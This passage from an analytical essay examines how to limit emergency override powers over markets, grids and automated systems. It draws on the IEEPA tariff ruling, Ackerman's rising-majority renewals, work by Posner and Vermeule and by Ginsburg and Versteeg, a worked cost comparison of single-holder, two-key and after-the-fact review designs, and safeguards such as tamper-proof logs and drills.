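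Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for himself and two colleagues, compared the act with laws that do let presidents impose tariffs, which mention duties explicitly and set limits, such as a maximum of 15% for 150 days. He also noted that the government considered the declaration of an emergency unreviewable. Congress can end an emergency only by passing a law, which the president can veto, so in practice it needs two-thirds of both houses. Dozens of emergencies under the act are still in force, including one declared during the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago.

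Supporters of the tariffs argued that if the president may ban an import, he may also take the milder step of taxing it. The majority answered that a tax is a different kind of power, whatever its severity. That distinction helps prevent misuse, because a tariff, unlike a ban, brings in money for the government that imposes it. Similarly, an exchange's power to stop trading shouldn't allow it to charge traders for permission to continue.

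Lower courts ruled against the tariffs in 2025 but paused their own decisions, so the tariffs stayed in force until the Supreme Court ruled, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The law firm Paul Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs* dates the "reciprocal" tariffs, which were meant to reduce trade deficits, to April 2025, about ten months before the Supreme Court's ruling.

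### Rising majorities

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), an article about terrorism, Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a way to end emergencies without waiting for a court. The executive would be able to act alone only until the legislature could meet, and each renewal after that would need a larger majority.

| Period | Votes needed out of 100 | Opponents needed to end it |
|---|---|---|
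| First week or two | None | Not applicable |
| Next two months | 51 | 50 |
| Following two months | 60 | 41 |
| Following two months | 70 | 31 |
| Each later two months | 80 | 21 |

Ackerman reasoned that a frightened or loyal majority might renew an emergency indefinitely, but would need the opposition's support to reach 80%. Under this rule, the first order for the Campbell coal plant would have lapsed within weeks unless legislators voted to renew it. By December 2025, four-fifths of them would have had to agree that an emergency still existed.

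When renewal requires 80 votes out of 100, 21 members can end an override that is still needed, or demand favours for their votes. A government that loses the vote may also get the same result through an ordinary law or a decree, so rising majorities work best when the holder of the override power has no such alternative.

Ackerman's scheme does nothing in an event lasting minutes, because a legislature can't meet in that time. It could be adapted in two ways. Legislators could vote on the standing authority instead of each use, so that an exchange's power to halt trading would lapse every few years unless a growing majority renewed it. Alternatively, longer halts could require more approvals, with one person able to stop trading for 15 minutes, two needed for an hour and three for the rest of the day. The second is closer to Ackerman's purpose, because it makes a long override harder to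 keep than a short one.

### Whether law or politics restrains the holder

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule doubt that legal limits are very effective in a crisis. Their 2009 paper *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* compares the US government's responses to the terrorist attacks of September 2001 and the financial crisis of 2008. Congress gave the executive large new powers both times. In 2008 the Treasury asked for about $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets, with wide discretion over how to spend it. When the House rejected the plan, share prices plunged, and Congress soon passed a version that kept the core of the request and added some oversight.

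They argue that legislators and judges know less than the executive and face a public demanding action, so they have little choice but to agree. Courts defer to the executive at first and reassert themselves once fear fades. The Supreme Court ruled against the government over detainees at Guantanamo Bay in 2006 and 2008, but neither ruling ordered anyone's release. They think politics restrains the executive more effectively. President Bush deferred to Congress more in 2008 than in 2001, which they attribute to his lost popularity and credibility, not to any difference in the law.

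In *The Executive Unbound, Pandemic Edition*, Posner (2020) later conceded that he and Vermeule had overstated parts of their case in a book that grew out of this article. He also doubted their optimism about a powerful president with weak institutional checks, since voters might elect someone who would abuse the office.

*The Bound Executive* (Ginsburg and Versteeg, 2020) surveyed more than 100 countries and found that courts and legislatures had constrained governments during the pandemic. Courts insisted on proper procedure, reviewed restrictions on rights and sometimes ordered governments to do more. Ginsburg and Versteeg think the type of crisis affects how constrained the executive is. A pandemic moves slowly, and national governments need information and help from local ones, whereas in a security crisis the executive holds most of the information.

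On that reasoning, a crash lasting 20 minutes is the worst case for courts and legislatures, so Posner and Vermeule are probably right that neither will restrain anyone while it lasts. But politics won't restrain anyone either, because the people who can act within minutes are exchange staff, grid operators and engineers at AI companies. Voters can't remove them and may never learn their names.

Their evidence also comes largely from powers that Congress granted in a panic. Governments and exchanges can write overrides for automated systems in calm years, without the pressure of fear, and software can enforce some of the limits. An operator whose account has no permission to cancel trades can't cancel them, however frightened or corrupt the operator is. Such a limit doesn't depend on anyone's obedience, but nobody can waive it in an emergency that its designers didn't foresee.

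### When a second approval is worth having

Suppose that each year there is a 2% chance of a crisis in which an override would prevent 100 monetary units of harm, and a 5% chance that the holder misuses the power and causes 30 units of harm. Requiring a second key cuts the chance of misuse to 1%, but it also causes delay, so the override prevents only 80 units of harm in a crisis.

| | One holder | Two keys |
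|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented per year | 2% × 100 = 2.0 | 2% × 80 = 1.6 |
| Harm from misuse per year | 5% × 30 = 1.5 | 1% × 30 = 0.3 |
| Value of the power per year | 0.5 | 1.3 |

Requiring a second key reduces protection by 0.4 a year and harm from misuse by 1.2 a year. Without the second key, the override power is barely worth having, and it would do more harm than good if the yearly chance of misuse rose above about 6.7%. There would also be five cases of misuse for every two real crises.

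One number can change the answer while the others stay the same.

| Number | Value in the example | One holder is better if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a crisis | 2% | Above 6% |
| Harm from each misuse | 30 | Below 10 |
| One holder's yearly chance of misuse | 5% | Below about 2.3% |
| Harm prevented with two keys | 80 | Below 40 |

The last row matters most for fast events. If a crash does most of its damage in five minutes and the second approver takes ten to answer, the override might prevent only 20. A power that needs two approvers would then be worth 0.1 a year, compared with 0.5 for one with a single holder.

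Reviewing an override afterwards can work better than leaving one holder unchecked or requiring a second key. Suppose one holder acts immediately, and a reviewer who can reverse a misuse within an hour cuts its harm from 30 to 10. The power is then worth 2.0 minus 0.5, or 1.5 a year. Review is better than a second key if it reduces the harm to below 14. It can't do that for irreversible misuse, such as sending money to a thief.

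Nobody has good figures for the chance of misuse, so these calculations are most useful for finding out what a disagreement is about. Two officials who disagree about whether an override should require a second person's approval may agree about the chance of a crisis and differ only over how long the second approver would take to answer the phone, which they can test.

### What each limit stops and what it costs

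| Limit | Misuse it addresses | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow purpose | False emergencies, favouring insiders | None, unless the crisis falls outside the purpose |
| Published reasons | False emergencies, favouring insiders, failing to act | Seconds, if a full statement can follow later |
| Sunset | Keeping the power too long | None at first, but renewal takes time |
| Independent logs | Trading on advance knowledge, stolen controls | Almost none |
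| Review | All six, after the fact | None if it comes afterwards |
| Compensation | False emergencies, favouring insiders | None directly, but holders may hesitate |
| Ban on trading by deciders | Trading on advance knowledge | None |
| Drills | Failing to act, stolen controls | None, and they usually make the response faster |

Requiring published reasons need not delay an intervention. An operator could choose a reason, such as a failed price feed, from a short list and publish a full explanation the next day. Regulators should also have to give reasons when they refuse a formal request to act, so that refusals can be challenged as well as interventions.

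An expiry date limits whoever holds an emergency power only if someone else decides whether to renew it. The Campbell orders expired on time, but the plant kept running because the issuer renewed them. Germany's constitutional court is stricter about emergency borrowing, because it demands more detailed reasons each time the borrowing is repeated.

A log protects against misuse only if the holder of the power can't edit it. The software could send each entry to the regulator immediately, so that an attacker who seized the operator's computers couldn't erase the regulator's copy. With such entries, the London Metal Exchange's regulator would have learned within hours that the nickel price bands were switched off. The log should also record who knew about a planned stop and when, so that investigators could compare this information with trading records.

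Review alone did not compensate the people harmed in Michigan, and the Energy Department, which had misjudged the emergency, did not bear the cost of its orders. Keeping the Campbell plant open had cost a net $43 million by May 2026, according to the owner's lawyer, quoted by Canary Media. Danis (2026), in *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act*, put the cost at up to $180 million by March and wrote that customers across the Midwest would pay even if a court overturned the orders. Both sources had a stake, since the owner wanted to recover its costs and Danis worked on a brief against the department.

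Officials who have to pay personally for an override might be too cautious to stop a real crash. The institution should therefore pay instead, and short pauses made in good faith could be exempt.

The Federal Reserve adopted strict trading rules in 2022, after two of its regional presidents left amid criticism of their trades during the pandemic. Senior officials can't buy individual shares, must give 45 days' notice of other trades and can't trade during periods of heightened financial stress. A similar ban for officials who can override automated systems would also have to cover their family members, exchange staff and engineers at AI companies, since any of them might learn of a stop in advance. It would discourage some people with useful market experience from taking the job.

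Drills, like live tests of a kill switch, can themselves cause harm. During a drill in January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency sent a false warning of an incoming missile to phones across the state. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to those phones, partly because it had no cancellation message ready. A drill for a trading halt should therefore include lifting the halt.
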